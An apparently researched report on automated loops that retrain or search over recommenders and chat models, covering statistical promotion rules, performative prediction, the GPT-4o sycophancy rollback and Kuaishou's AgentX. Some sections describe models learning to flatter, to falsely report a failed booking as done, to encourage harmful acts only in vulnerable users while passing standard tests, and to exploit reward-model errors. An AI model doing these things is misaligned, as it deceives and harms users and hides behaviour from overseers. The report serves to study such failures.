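REUSE, the team's own rule, reports to the agent only which candidate it promoted, if any, and never the scores. It compares two versions on the examples that exactly one of them gets right, and calculates how likely the candidate would be to win at least as many as it did if each were a coin toss. If there are 100 such examples and the candidate wins 60, the probability is 2.8%, which would pass an ordinary 5% test.

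REUSE demands far more, because it divides one error allowance α among all the comparisons that could arise. In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets

δ = α / [t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹]

C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions. With α at 5% and eight candidates, the limit in the first round is 0.16%, and REUSE reserves part of that for estimating the size of the gain. A candidate with 60 wins fails, while one with 70 wins passes, at 0.004%. By the third round, after one promotion, the limit is about 0.0005%, so 70 wins are no longer enough. These limits ensure that the probability that every promotion in the run is a real improvement is at least 1 − α.

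Promoting the highest scorer gave the final program almost exactly the same true improvement as REUSE, although 19% of its promotions were false. The false promotions mainly harmed the record of which changes had helped, and a loop that plans its next proposals from that record may build on changes that did nothing. With 10,000 evaluation examples, promoting the highest scorer still made 71 false promotions, but its optimism gap fell to 0.15 points. The corrected test, which had been far too cautious with less data, reached an improvement of 6.90 points, compared with 7.19 for REUSE.

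All of these scores are offline, so the 19% is not an estimate for live tests. Sun and colleagues attribute false promotions to choosing the best of several candidates, to testing over many rounds, and to adapting later candidates to the same evaluation set. The first two cause errors even when every round uses new data, so they affect live tests as well. Adaptation should matter less in live tests, because the agent writes its proposal before next week's viewing happens. But live gains are often around a tenth of a percent, which is harder to separate from noise than the seven-point improvement in this experiment.

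### Trying edits before a full evaluation

An automated loop wastes a place in the product when it promotes a candidate by mistake, and an evaluation when it rejects one. *Try Before You Evolve* measures the wasted evaluations for three existing agents, which propose one edit at a time and fully retrain the recommender to score it. Only 37 of 90 retrainings yielded an edit that the agents kept.

The paper's remedy, RecRSI, proposes three edits and tests each for the first 15% of the full training steps. It scores these trials with the same ranking measure that decides promotion, then runs a full retraining only for the best edit. This raised the share of full retrainings that yielded a kept edit to 23 of 30.

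The median trial took 81 to 103 seconds and the median full retraining took 236 to 788 seconds, depending on the dataset and model. With the same number of full retrainings, RecRSI's ranking quality on a dataset of CD reviews was 41.7% higher than that of the best existing agent. When every agent instead had one hour of computing time, RecRSI completed eight rounds and the others 11 to 20, and its lead shrank to 8.7%.

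The trials seem better at rejecting bad edits than at identifying the best one. In a separate check on seven groups of old edits, the edit with the best trial score was the best edit in three groups, compared with about two expected by chance. But when the chosen edit beat the current code in its trial, 11 of 13 full retrainings ended in promotion, compared with two of seven when it didn't. An agent could therefore skip a full retraining when no edit beats the current code in a trial.

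These results are all offline too. A team could apply the same idea to live tests by testing each candidate on a small share of traffic for a day before a longer test. That would score candidates by production outcomes, but a day of data is noisy, and people may click on something simply because it is new.

### Reusing past live tests

Live tests take so many resources that their results are worth keeping. Jiang and colleagues built their agent around the record of earlier experiments at Kuaishou, and their offline benchmark contains 310 past strategies from three parts of a shopping app. The agent splits each experiment report into separate strategies and stores their settings, results and risks in a tree organised by business area, part of the app, stage of recommendation and objective. For a new request, it retrieves strategies that worked in similar places and adapts them. People may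 block a proposal that could harm the system, but they do not edit it.

After each live test, the agent multiplies each measured change by a confidence weight between 0 and 1. It then adds up the weighted gains on its main metrics and subtracts a penalty for weighted losses on *guardrail* metrics, which the change is not supposed to harm. If sales rise by 3% with a weight of 0.9, watch time (a guardrail metric) falls by 0.5% with a weight of 0.6, and the penalty factor is 4, the score is 2.7 − 4 × 0.3 = 1.5. Because the weights also shrink uncertain losses, a noisy test can make a risky change look safer than it is.

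Jiang and colleagues compared five rounds of the agent's work with expert tuning. Each test covered 10% of traffic, and the main outcome was the value of goods sold.

| | Time | Change in value of goods sold | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, round 1 | 1 day | +1.12% | −3.38 to 5.62 |
| Agent, round 2 | 1 day | +2.57% | 0.20 to 4.93 |
| Agent, round 3 | 2 days | +2.90% | 0.38 to 5.43 |
| Agent, round 4 | 2 days | +3.25% | 1.41 to 5.10 |
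| Agent, round 5 | 2 days | +4.83% | 2.38 to 7.27 |
| Experts, final version | 14 days | +2.68% | −0.22 to 5.58 |

The intervals overlap heavily, so the steady rise may not reflect learning. If they are 95% intervals from independent tests, the agent's lead over the experts is 2.15 points with an interval of about −1.6 to 5.9, so there may be no real difference. The fifth version's gain is also probably an overestimate, because it is the highest of five noisy results. All four of that version's guardrail metrics rose, but each interval includes zero, and orders rose less than with the experts' version (1.05% against 2.25%).

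The agent finished in eight days and the experts in 14. The experts were faster per iteration, at 1.4 days compared with the agent's 1.6, but they went through ten iterations. The agent saved time by stopping after fewer.

The evidence that past tests helped comes from a model judge, whose average rating of the agent's proposals fell from 8.13 to 6.39 out of 10 without the stored strategies. Jiang and colleagues did not run a live test of the agent without its record, so the record's value in live use is unmeasured.

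## Where retraining and outcome search lead to different behaviour

A deployed model can change the data that later versions learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a bank charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. A recommender has a similar effect if promoting a topic makes viewers more interested in it. When predictions have this effect, scheduled retraining and closed-loop search can settle on different behaviour, even if both use the same measure of success.

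### A worked example

Suppose Ines's video service promotes sailing videos with strength θ, which is the only weight in a very simple model. Once viewers have got used to the promotion, their average interest in sailing is

interest = 1 + 0.25θ

and the service's average gain per viewer is

gain = θ × interest − θ²/2

The last term is the cost of pushing other videos down the page.

A retraining run measures interest from the logs and picks the θ that would give the highest gain if interest stayed at that level. That θ equals the measured interest, so each run computes θₜ₊₁ = 1 + 0.25θₜ.

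| | Strength θ | Interest once viewers respond | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Run 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Run 2 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 0.86 |
| Run 3 | 1.3125 | 1.33 | 0.88 |
| Where retraining settles | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Where search settles | 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Retraining settles at 1.33 because interest is then also 1.33, so another run returns the same θ.

In a search, the strength θ is a setting in Φ. The search serves several values of θ to different groups of viewers, waits for their interest to respond, and keeps the value with the highest gain. With the response included, the gain is θ − θ²/4, which is highest at θ = 2. If the service then let the nightly run set θ again, the run would measure an interest of 1.5, cut θ to 1.5, and gradually return it to 1.33 over the following nights.

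The search does better because it raises viewers' interest. Whether viewers are better off depends on how they regard their new interest. The gain is 0.44 at θ = 1.33 and zero at θ = 2 when judged by their interest before any promotion, which was 1. If they are glad to have discovered sailing, 1.00 is a fair measure of the gain. The search would select θ = 2 in either case.

### When retraining settles

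Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that results when a model with weights θ is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on an example z. Retraining then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if this rule returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error on the data that it produces itself:

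θ_opt = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ)

In the example, 1.33 is stable and 2 is optimal, with the error defined as the negative of the gain.

Their main theorem says that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity of the data, ε, is how far the data can move when θ changes by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their best values. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the weights or the data change. Retraining settles if the data react weakly enough to the model, where γ and β set the threshold.

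Each run multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example, ε is 0.25 and both γ and β are 1, so the distance shrinks to a quarter with every run, from 1.33 to 0.33, 0.08 and 0.02.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe a model that predicts a number between 0 and 1, where the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least a half and 1 if it is lower. With retraining, its prediction alternates between 1 and 0 for ever, because each retraining fits the model to the outcome of its previous prediction.

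They also show that when the error function is well behaved, a stable point is at most 2Lε/γ from an optimal one, where L is how fast the error can change with the data. In the example, if the service caps promotion at 2, this limit is 1 and the actual distance is 0.67.

The gap between retraining and outcome search grows quickly as feedback gets stronger. If interest is 1 + εθ, where θ is the strength of promotion and ε is the strength of feedback, retraining settles at 1/(1 − ε), while the best value for a search is 1/(1 − 2ε). *Performative Prediction* gives formulas of the same form for a biased coin. When ε is 0.4, the two values are 1.67 and 5. When ε is between 0.5 and 1, retraining still settles, but a search has no best value because stronger promotion always raises the gain, so only a cap or a guardrail would stop it.

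### Later results on retraining

More recent work covers stronger feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose that watch time has a part s that does not depend on the model and a part that grows with the prediction p. Retraining then gives

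pₜ₊₁ = (s + b·pₜ)/(1 + r)

where b is the strength of the feedback and r is a penalty that the operator puts on large predictions. The predictions converge if the size of b is below 1 + r, and they settle at s/(1 + r − b).

With s = 1, b = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions go 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing. With a penalty of 3, they settle at 0.4. This underestimates watch time, but if b is the same for all videos, the predictions still rank them by s, which might stand for quality.

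If b differs between videos, even a stable ranking can be misleading. Suppose two equally good videos both have s = 1 and no penalty. If promotion does not affect how long people watch the first (b = 0) but does affect the second (b = 0.5), retraining settles on predictions of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The service will keep favouring the second video, although it is no better, because its viewers respond more to promotion.

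Hardt also shows how the strength of the feedback can be calculated from three successive models. In the sailing example, θ goes from 0 to 1 and then to 1.25, so the second step is a quarter of the first and the feedback is 0.25. An engineer who knew the formula for the gain could then calculate both 1.33 and 2 without testing a promotion of 2 on anyone. This fails if viewers' tastes are also changing for other reasons, because the steps then reflect both causes.

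*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to mixtures of models and proves a result that holds no matter how the data respond. But stability is a weaker property than optimality, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns that retraining may converge to a stable point that is suboptimal and potentially unfair.

The review also lists training methods that estimate how a change in θ will affect the data and account for that effect. Such a method would aim for 2 in the sailing example, although it adjusts only θ and never proposes a new configuration. The difference in behaviour between retraining and search therefore comes from whether the procedure accounts for how the data respond. Ordinary retraining does not, and a search does so only if its tests last long enough.

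### The length of the test

Suppose the service has settled at a strength of 1.33, where the gain is 0.89, and tries a strength of 2 on some of its viewers. If it measures the gain before their interest responds, it gets 2 × 1.33 − 2 = 0.67 and rejects the change. If it measures the gain after their interest has responded, it gets 1.00 and adopts the change.

When a share q of the response has happened, the gain is 0.67 + 0.33q. The candidate pulls ahead when the gain passes 0.89, which happens once q passes two thirds. If interest closes a tenth of the remaining gap each day, this happens on day 11. But an A/B test usually averages the outcome over its whole run, and that average does not pass 0.89 until day 26, so the candidate would fail a week-long test but pass a month-long one.

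If tests end before interest changes at all, every alternative to 1.33 does worse. A fast search would therefore stay at 1.33, as retraining does, however many candidates it tried.

People respond to a new model at different speeds. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) models a population whose response depends on its current state as well as on the model in use, with groups that learn about a new model at different rates. A fixed-length test could therefore measure some groups after they have adjusted and others before.

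An operator who retrains a model can deploy each update immediately or first collect more data from the current model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that deploying too eagerly can shift the data in ways that hamper convergence.

### Hidden incentives and population-based training

The idea that an outer loop can make a learner change its users predates language-model agents. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can score better by predicting better or by making their environment easier to predict. They call the incentive to change the environment *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. They built two simple tests to see which training methods expose it.

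In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step, which makes the current prediction worse and a later one easier. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number.

Their other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The learning rule counts only the current reward, so the agent should always defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

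The outer loop was *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners without an outer loop almost always passed both tests. With the outer loop and a large population, they often failed, although the performance measure had not changed.

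This happens because a learner that has made its environment easier scores higher when the outer loop compares the population. The outer loop then copies its weights, even though the learner's own learning rule never rewarded the behaviour. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain such a learner, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

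Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users return more often when the articles interest them more. The team ran 20 trials with 20 learners each and scored the learners on how accurately they predicted clicks. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests both faster and by more in total. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller shifts below it.

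In this report's terms, each learner does online retraining and the outer loop is a search scored by results in the simulated environment. The experiments show that adding such a loop can change what a system learns while its metric stays the same, but they are little evidence of how often this happens in products. The environments are toys, and Krueger and colleagues built the recommender so that its choices would change users. Their outer loop also copies weights, so it can select this behaviour more directly than YouTube's agents, which pick settings and train a new model for each.

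Leaving out the outer loop does not always prevent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Without one, agents trained with a common method called Q-learning kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation and defection follow defection, which made cooperating look as good as defecting.

The team's remedy, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the environment, so if a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit. This reduced failures to near the normal level in both unit tests, with some exceptions in small populations, but it did not work well in the recommender simulation.

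### Later simulations of recommenders

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply a different remedy to the same simulated recommender. They score an action as if users' preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. Suppose the default in the sailing example is a strength of 1.33. A strength of 2 would then earn 0.67 however long the test lasted, because the calculation holds interest at 1.33. Raising interest would therefore not increase the system's score.

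This removes the incentive to change users' preferences, but a system can still change them as a side effect of pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that accidental changes be unlikely to do harm, which is difficult to prove. The method also needs a reliable causal model of users, because experiments cannot, in general, measure what preferences would have become over more than one step.

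*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares two simulated recommenders, neither of which has an outer loop. The one that planned for long-run engagement scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the one that considered only the immediate response. But the first did worse on measures of whether it had shifted users' preferences in acceptable ways. The second shifted preferences in the same direction but much less. Rewarding later outcomes can therefore create an incentive to change users' preferences even when nothing is searching over configurations.

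### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined all three mechanisms. OpenAI retrained the model with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model personalised its responses through memory. The update also went through one round of selection by production outcome, in which people proposed the candidate and, after an A/B test, decided to launch it.

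OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It has seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

The ratings also help to explain why the live test did not catch the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, so the ratings were both a training reward and part of the test score. If people tend to approve of answers that flatter them, training makes such answers more common, and the test then counts the extra approval as an improvement. The company's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy, which could have contradicted this result.

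OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could help if people tire of flattery after a few weeks. But as the sailing example shows, a longer-term measure also rewards a system for changing what people like, and some users may come to depend on being agreed with.

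OpenAI's other commitments rely less on user approval. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It published no figures from the original test.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training on human preferences can increase agreement with users' mistaken beliefs. The training first fits a reward model to people's choices between answers, then adjusts the language model to score highly on it. To a first approximation, agreement increases if answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than those that don't.

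A small difference in reward can greatly change how often a model gives an answer. In the standard form of this training, the ideal model is found by multiplying the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/κ) and rescaling, where κ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, agreeing answers score 0.2 higher, and κ is also 0.2. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, so the trained model agrees 54% of the time. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to prevent this increase.

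### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model trains repeatedly on its users' approval. They started with a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its answers on the users' behalf, and the model trained on the best and worst conversations.

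They tried four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-like talks, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with extreme views.

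These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Similar training also increased them in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The team then made only 2% of users in the therapy setting willing to reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognise those users from details in their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The behaviour is stored in the shared weights θ, but it appears only when the user's description u contains such details. This also makes it hard to detect, and the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's.

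Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both could backfire. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about the result, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

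These experiments repeatedly retrained the model with a fixed configuration. Nothing proposed a new objective or compared configurations, so manipulation does not require a search over Φ. In the sailing example, a training run estimates viewers' interest and treats it as fixed. In these experiments, training instead rewards the model for the user's reaction, so the model learns to do whatever produces that reaction. Personalisation also matters, because the model could single out vulnerable users only if the prompt contained information about them.

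Language models simulated all the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that their set-up for advice on harmful choices is unrealistic. Most of their experiments used conversations of one or two turns. Training on longer conversations, up to ten turns, was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm.

Using feedback from real users carries some of the same risks in milder form. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often people will give a chatbot's answers a "love" reaction. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95, but the paper warns that using the reward model alone would put too much weight on a positive tone.

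*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the model behind its social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta deployed eight more versions, each trained partly on recent conversations with users. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight increased both how regularly and how much people used the characters. The process combines retraining on new data with a search guided by production outcomes, in which engineers propose the changes and run the tests.

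The team was cautious about learning directly from users' behaviour and based its main reward on the preferences of trained annotators. It used predictions of whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples, and it describes using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

The twelfth version was the exception. On prompts from real users, the reward model rated its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50–65%. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, the share of days on which people used the characters barely changed, and the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. The new version had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and the team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

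A live test of engagement was enough to reveal those errors because they did not carry over to real users. But a version that increased engagement by flattering people would have done better on the same test.

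## What the words automated and self-improvement add

The phrase "automated self-improvement" combines three claims about a system: that software proposes and tests changes, that software decides which ones to promote, and that the process improves whatever does the proposing. Any of these can be true without the others. The claims about proposing and promoting give four combinations:

| | People promote | Software promotes |
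|---|---|---|
| **People propose** | OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o | Changes under the launch rule that Chou studies |
| **Software proposes** | YouTube's search | CORAL |

The degree of automation does not distinguish search from retraining. The nightly run at Ines's video service trains, checks and installs a model with nobody involved. It is more automated than YouTube's search, but it is still retraining because it never generates a new configuration. Engineers who think of every change themselves and keep the ones that win their A/B tests are searching with very little automation.

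### Where people take part

In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues classify research on self-improvement by what the system improves and by how people take part. They distinguish four things that a system can improve:

| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | An agent rewrites its own prompts or tools | 393 |
| Its weights, through training | A model trains on data it generated | 340 |
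| Its evaluator | A judge model gets better at scoring answers | 318 |
| The research process | Agents propose hypotheses and run experiments | 139 |

The other 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety.

The survey also defines three levels of human involvement. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews each change. With a *human on the loop*, software produces the score, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a *closed loop*, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. In closed-loop search, however, "closed" means that the results of one round feed into the next. YouTube's search is closed in that sense even though people review its results.

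Nearly all the surveyed papers describe systems with a human on the loop and a fixed external evaluator. Very few describe a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review, the combination that Chen and colleagues consider most consequential.

These counts are approximate because scripts sorted the papers by keyword and a single annotator corrected the errors. The search favoured recent papers on busy topics, so 74% of the sample dates from 2026, and about 54 of the 379 papers added in a second round are only loosely related to the subject. The sample includes work inside AI companies only if the companies published it. The counts therefore reflect research activity rather than how common each kind of loop is in products. The classification also doesn't cover whether a loop's objective, such as viewing time, is still the right one to maximise.

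Deployed systems involve people at different points:

| System | What people do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's search | Supply the initial idea and review the final metrics | On the loop |
| AgenticRecTune | Review proposed settings before live tests | In the loop |
| CORAL | Supervise an agent that changes the live service directly | Between on the loop and closed |
| AgentX | Approve each idea before the agents write code, and review launches | In the loop |

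Wu and colleagues write in their introduction that AgenticRecTune no longer requires human effort, which is hard to reconcile with the required review. Azhar and colleagues describe human supervision of CORAL as a stage on the way to autonomous operation within guardrails.

The timing of a review determines which mistakes it can catch. AgenticRecTune's reviewer can stop a harmful setting before it reaches any reader, but has to judge it without live results. YouTube's engineers review final metrics that include live results, but by then some viewers have already used the new version.

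### Three definitions

Under Chen and colleagues' broad definition, a system improves itself if it helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better".

A narrower definition comes from Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. They describe an agent as a model with weights θ and a scaffold Σ, which is their word for the harness. Self-improvement is then an update

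(θₜ₊₁, Σₜ₊₁) = U(all versions so far, signal from running the agent)

The update must last beyond the current task, and the signal must come from the agent's own activity, such as its results or its criticism of them. An agent can change itself directly by editing Σ, or indirectly by producing data that a training procedure uses to update θ.

The indirect route resembles scheduled retraining, because Ines's ranker also influences the logs used to train its next weights. Ren and colleagues limit their definition to agents built on large general-purpose models, which excludes this ranker, but their formula would fit it.

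The strictest of the three definitions is by Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford thesis. It requires a system that keeps improving itself, without help, better than its creators could improve it. Such a system must have three properties:

- It continues to add new knowledge to its weights after its initial training, without losing existing abilities.
- It generates its own training signal and gains more from it than existing human data can provide.
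- It chooses the learning algorithm itself.

Yang studies these properties in separate projects and calls the thesis a small step towards such a system.

The definitions disagree even about simple cases:

| Case | Chen and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot revises a draft before replying | Yes | No, because nothing lasts | No |
| An agent improves its own instructions and keeps the edit | Yes | Yes | No, because its weights stay the same |
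| A model trains on problems it wrote, using an algorithm that engineers chose | Yes | Yes | No, because it did not choose the algorithm |

### Whether YouTube's loop improves itself

YouTube's loop is arguably not self-improvement, because the model making the improvements does not itself improve. Google's Gemini model proposes changes to a ranker, and the ranker gets better while Gemini's weights stay the same.

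One reply is that Gemini, the experiment journal and the ranker form a single system that improves through its own activity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives this some support by arguing that recursive improvement can run through a combination of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, so it does not require one AI to rewrite itself.

But if the system's boundary can go anywhere, almost any system that gets updated can count as self-improving. A ranker and the nightly script that trains it, for example, together form a system that updates itself. A narrow enough boundary rules out nearly everything, because even an agent that rewrites its own instructions usually doesn't change its weights. Two people could then agree on every fact about a loop but disagree about whether it improves itself, because they drew the boundary differently.

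A more useful question is whether the changes a loop keeps improve its later rounds of search. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly counts a system as recursive if a change it retains alters how it produces its next improvement. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, keeps better and better programs, but the loop that generates them stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps modified versions of the agent itself, and these take part in the next cycle. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that learn, likewise calls the retention of useful changes "self-evolution" and reserves "recursive" for systems that also revise the improver.

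YouTube's loop produces a better ranker and a longer journal. Wang and colleagues describe no way that a better ranker would help Gemini propose further changes. The team's offline tests suggest that the journal does help. But Google Vizier also draws on past trials, and few people would call it self-improving. In both cases, the proposer has more information about the problem but works the same way as before. A stronger version of Gemini might well propose better changes, but it would come from outside the loop.

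### Testing for a better proposer

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives a test for whether a revised procedure is really better. Adapted to search, let G(P, Φ₀, n) be the true gain that a proposer P achieves in n tests when it starts from configuration Φ₀. A revised proposer P′ is better if

G(P′, Φ₀, n) > G(P, Φ₀, n)

Both proposers need the same starting point because gains tend to get harder to find. Suppose the agent at Ines's service raises average viewing from 420 to 427 minutes in 20 live tests. The service then revises the agent's instructions, and the next 20 tests raise viewing from 427 to 430. The gain fell from seven minutes to three, but the revision may still have helped. It added two minutes if the agent would have reached only 428 from 427 with its old instructions, and lost two minutes if the agent would have reached 432. The service can't tell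 which happened from a record of its results over time.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also argues that tracking successive versions can show whether improvement continues, but that crediting it to a better improvement process requires a controlled comparison.

A second control tests the effect of stored knowledge by running the revised agent without what it learned in earlier rounds. If its advantage disappears, the stored knowledge was responsible. Both comparisons should use new problems, because an agent may do better on old ones by learning their answers.

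### AgentX's search over the recommender

AgentX, a system at the short-video company Kuaishou, searches over changes to a recommender and separately edits the instructions of the agents that do the searching. *AgentX* describes the search in four steps:

1. A brainstorming agent turns a goal into a ranked list of ideas, using records of past experiments, knowledge of the code, data analysis and research papers. A person approves, revises, defers or rejects the ideas that pass its checks.
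2. A developing agent writes the code. New behaviour stays off unless someone turns on a switch.
3. An evaluation agent runs an A/B test and returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. To earn "keep", a change needs a statistically significant gain above a minimum size and no unacceptable harm elsewhere. People review cases in which a guardrail metric gives a moderate warning.
4. The system stores failed experiments along with their causes, so that the brainstorming agent can avoid repeating them.

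In one case, the agents boosted videos that people tend to share, save or replay. Watch time rose by 0.021%, which was not statistically reliable. The evaluation agent suggested that low-quality bait also attracts shares. In the next round, the agents boosted only videos above a threshold, varied the boost with how active the user was, and used a base score aimed at watch time, and watch time rose by 0.071%. The stored result appears to have improved the second proposal without any change to the agents' instructions.

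Over three weeks, three copies of the system ("workers" in the paper) produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached a live test and ten qualified for full launch. Most rejections (64.7%) occurred because the agents wanted to change a setting that was unavailable, usually one that another experiment was using.

Eight of the successful changes affected the main feed, where they raised time spent in the app by a combined 0.561%. The other two, in local services, added over 100 million yuan in annualised revenue. The paper compares each worker with an engineer who works by hand:

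| Per week | AgentX worker | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
| Changes ready for launch | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Gain in app time | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |
| Share of ideas that led to a launch-ready change | 2.7% | 5.1% |

AgentX's advantage comes from the volume of changes. These figures imply that a successful change to the main feed added about 0.07% if it came from AgentX, compared with about 0.2% if it came from an engineer. If most of the 100 tested changes had no effect, a 5% false positive rate would make four or five of the ten successes false positives, although the minimum effect size should reduce that number.

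In a separate study, AgentX reproduced models from 113 research papers and combined their components in 214 experiments. It sent 22 of the resulting models to live tests, and two qualified for launch. Together they raised live-streaming time by 0.865%.

### AgentX's edits to its own agents

The process that edits the agents changes one agent's instructions at a time. The underlying language model, the tools and the other agents stay fixed. An evaluator reads records of the agent's past work and writes a diagnosis, such as "the ideas do not cite evidence". Another agent turns the diagnosis into an edit. The system then runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks, a procedure the paper calls *paired replay*, and accepts the edit if

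score(new) − score(old) > ε

and the edit passes a safety check. The threshold ε is the smallest improvement that counts.

For the brainstorming agent, five rounds of edits raised the replay score from 3.76 to 4.90 out of 5. One accepted edit made the agent restate the goal, scope and constraints before suggesting anything. Another made it explain how each idea would affect the business. In other runs, some rounds lowered the score.

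The developing agent's replay tasks came from code changes that Kuaishou's engineers had already approved. The agent received only the requirements, and the evaluator compared its code with the engineers' version. On one complex module, the score rose from 2.60 to 4.90. In another case, an edit based on a wrong diagnosis cut the score from 3.67 to 1.80. According to the paper, paired replay keeps such edits out of use.

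AgentX therefore has the structure that YouTube's loop lacks, because it keeps changes to the proposer. Paired replay also gives both sets of instructions the same tasks, as a fair test requires. But the evidence does not show that the edits make the search over the recommender better:

- A language model scores the replays, so a higher score may mean only that the ideas are better presented.
- For the brainstorming agent, the replay tasks come from the same pool of records as the diagnoses, so they are not clearly new problems.
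- The sampled records, scoring criteria and replay tasks change from round to round, which makes the rise from 3.76 to 4.90 hard to interpret.
- The paper reports no live comparison between agents with the old instructions and agents with the new ones.

The paper credits "self-evolution" with the growth in live results over the three weeks. The number of experiments running at once rose from 15 to 60, the share of ideas that passed review rose from 15% to 45%, and launch-ready changes rose from two a week to five. But there was no control group, and any new system may speed up in its first weeks as its users fix early problems. Launch-ready changes also grew only 2.5 times while experiments grew fourfold. The counts are too small to show that quality fell, but they are no evidence that the average experiment got better.

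People have less control over edits to the agents' instructions than over the recommender. They approve every idea before the agents write code for it, but an edit takes effect once it passes the replay and the safety check. A mistake in the instructions can affect every later idea, not just one experiment as a mistake in an approved idea would.

Other recommenders also revise their agents' guidance in a separate process. In *EvoRec* (2026), two agents change the recommendation model in every round, while a third periodically uses the stored results to rewrite a library of methods. AgenticRecTune updates its library of written skills from A/B test results. *AgentX* criticises this approach because a test result does not show why a change worked, so the agents may store a false lesson.

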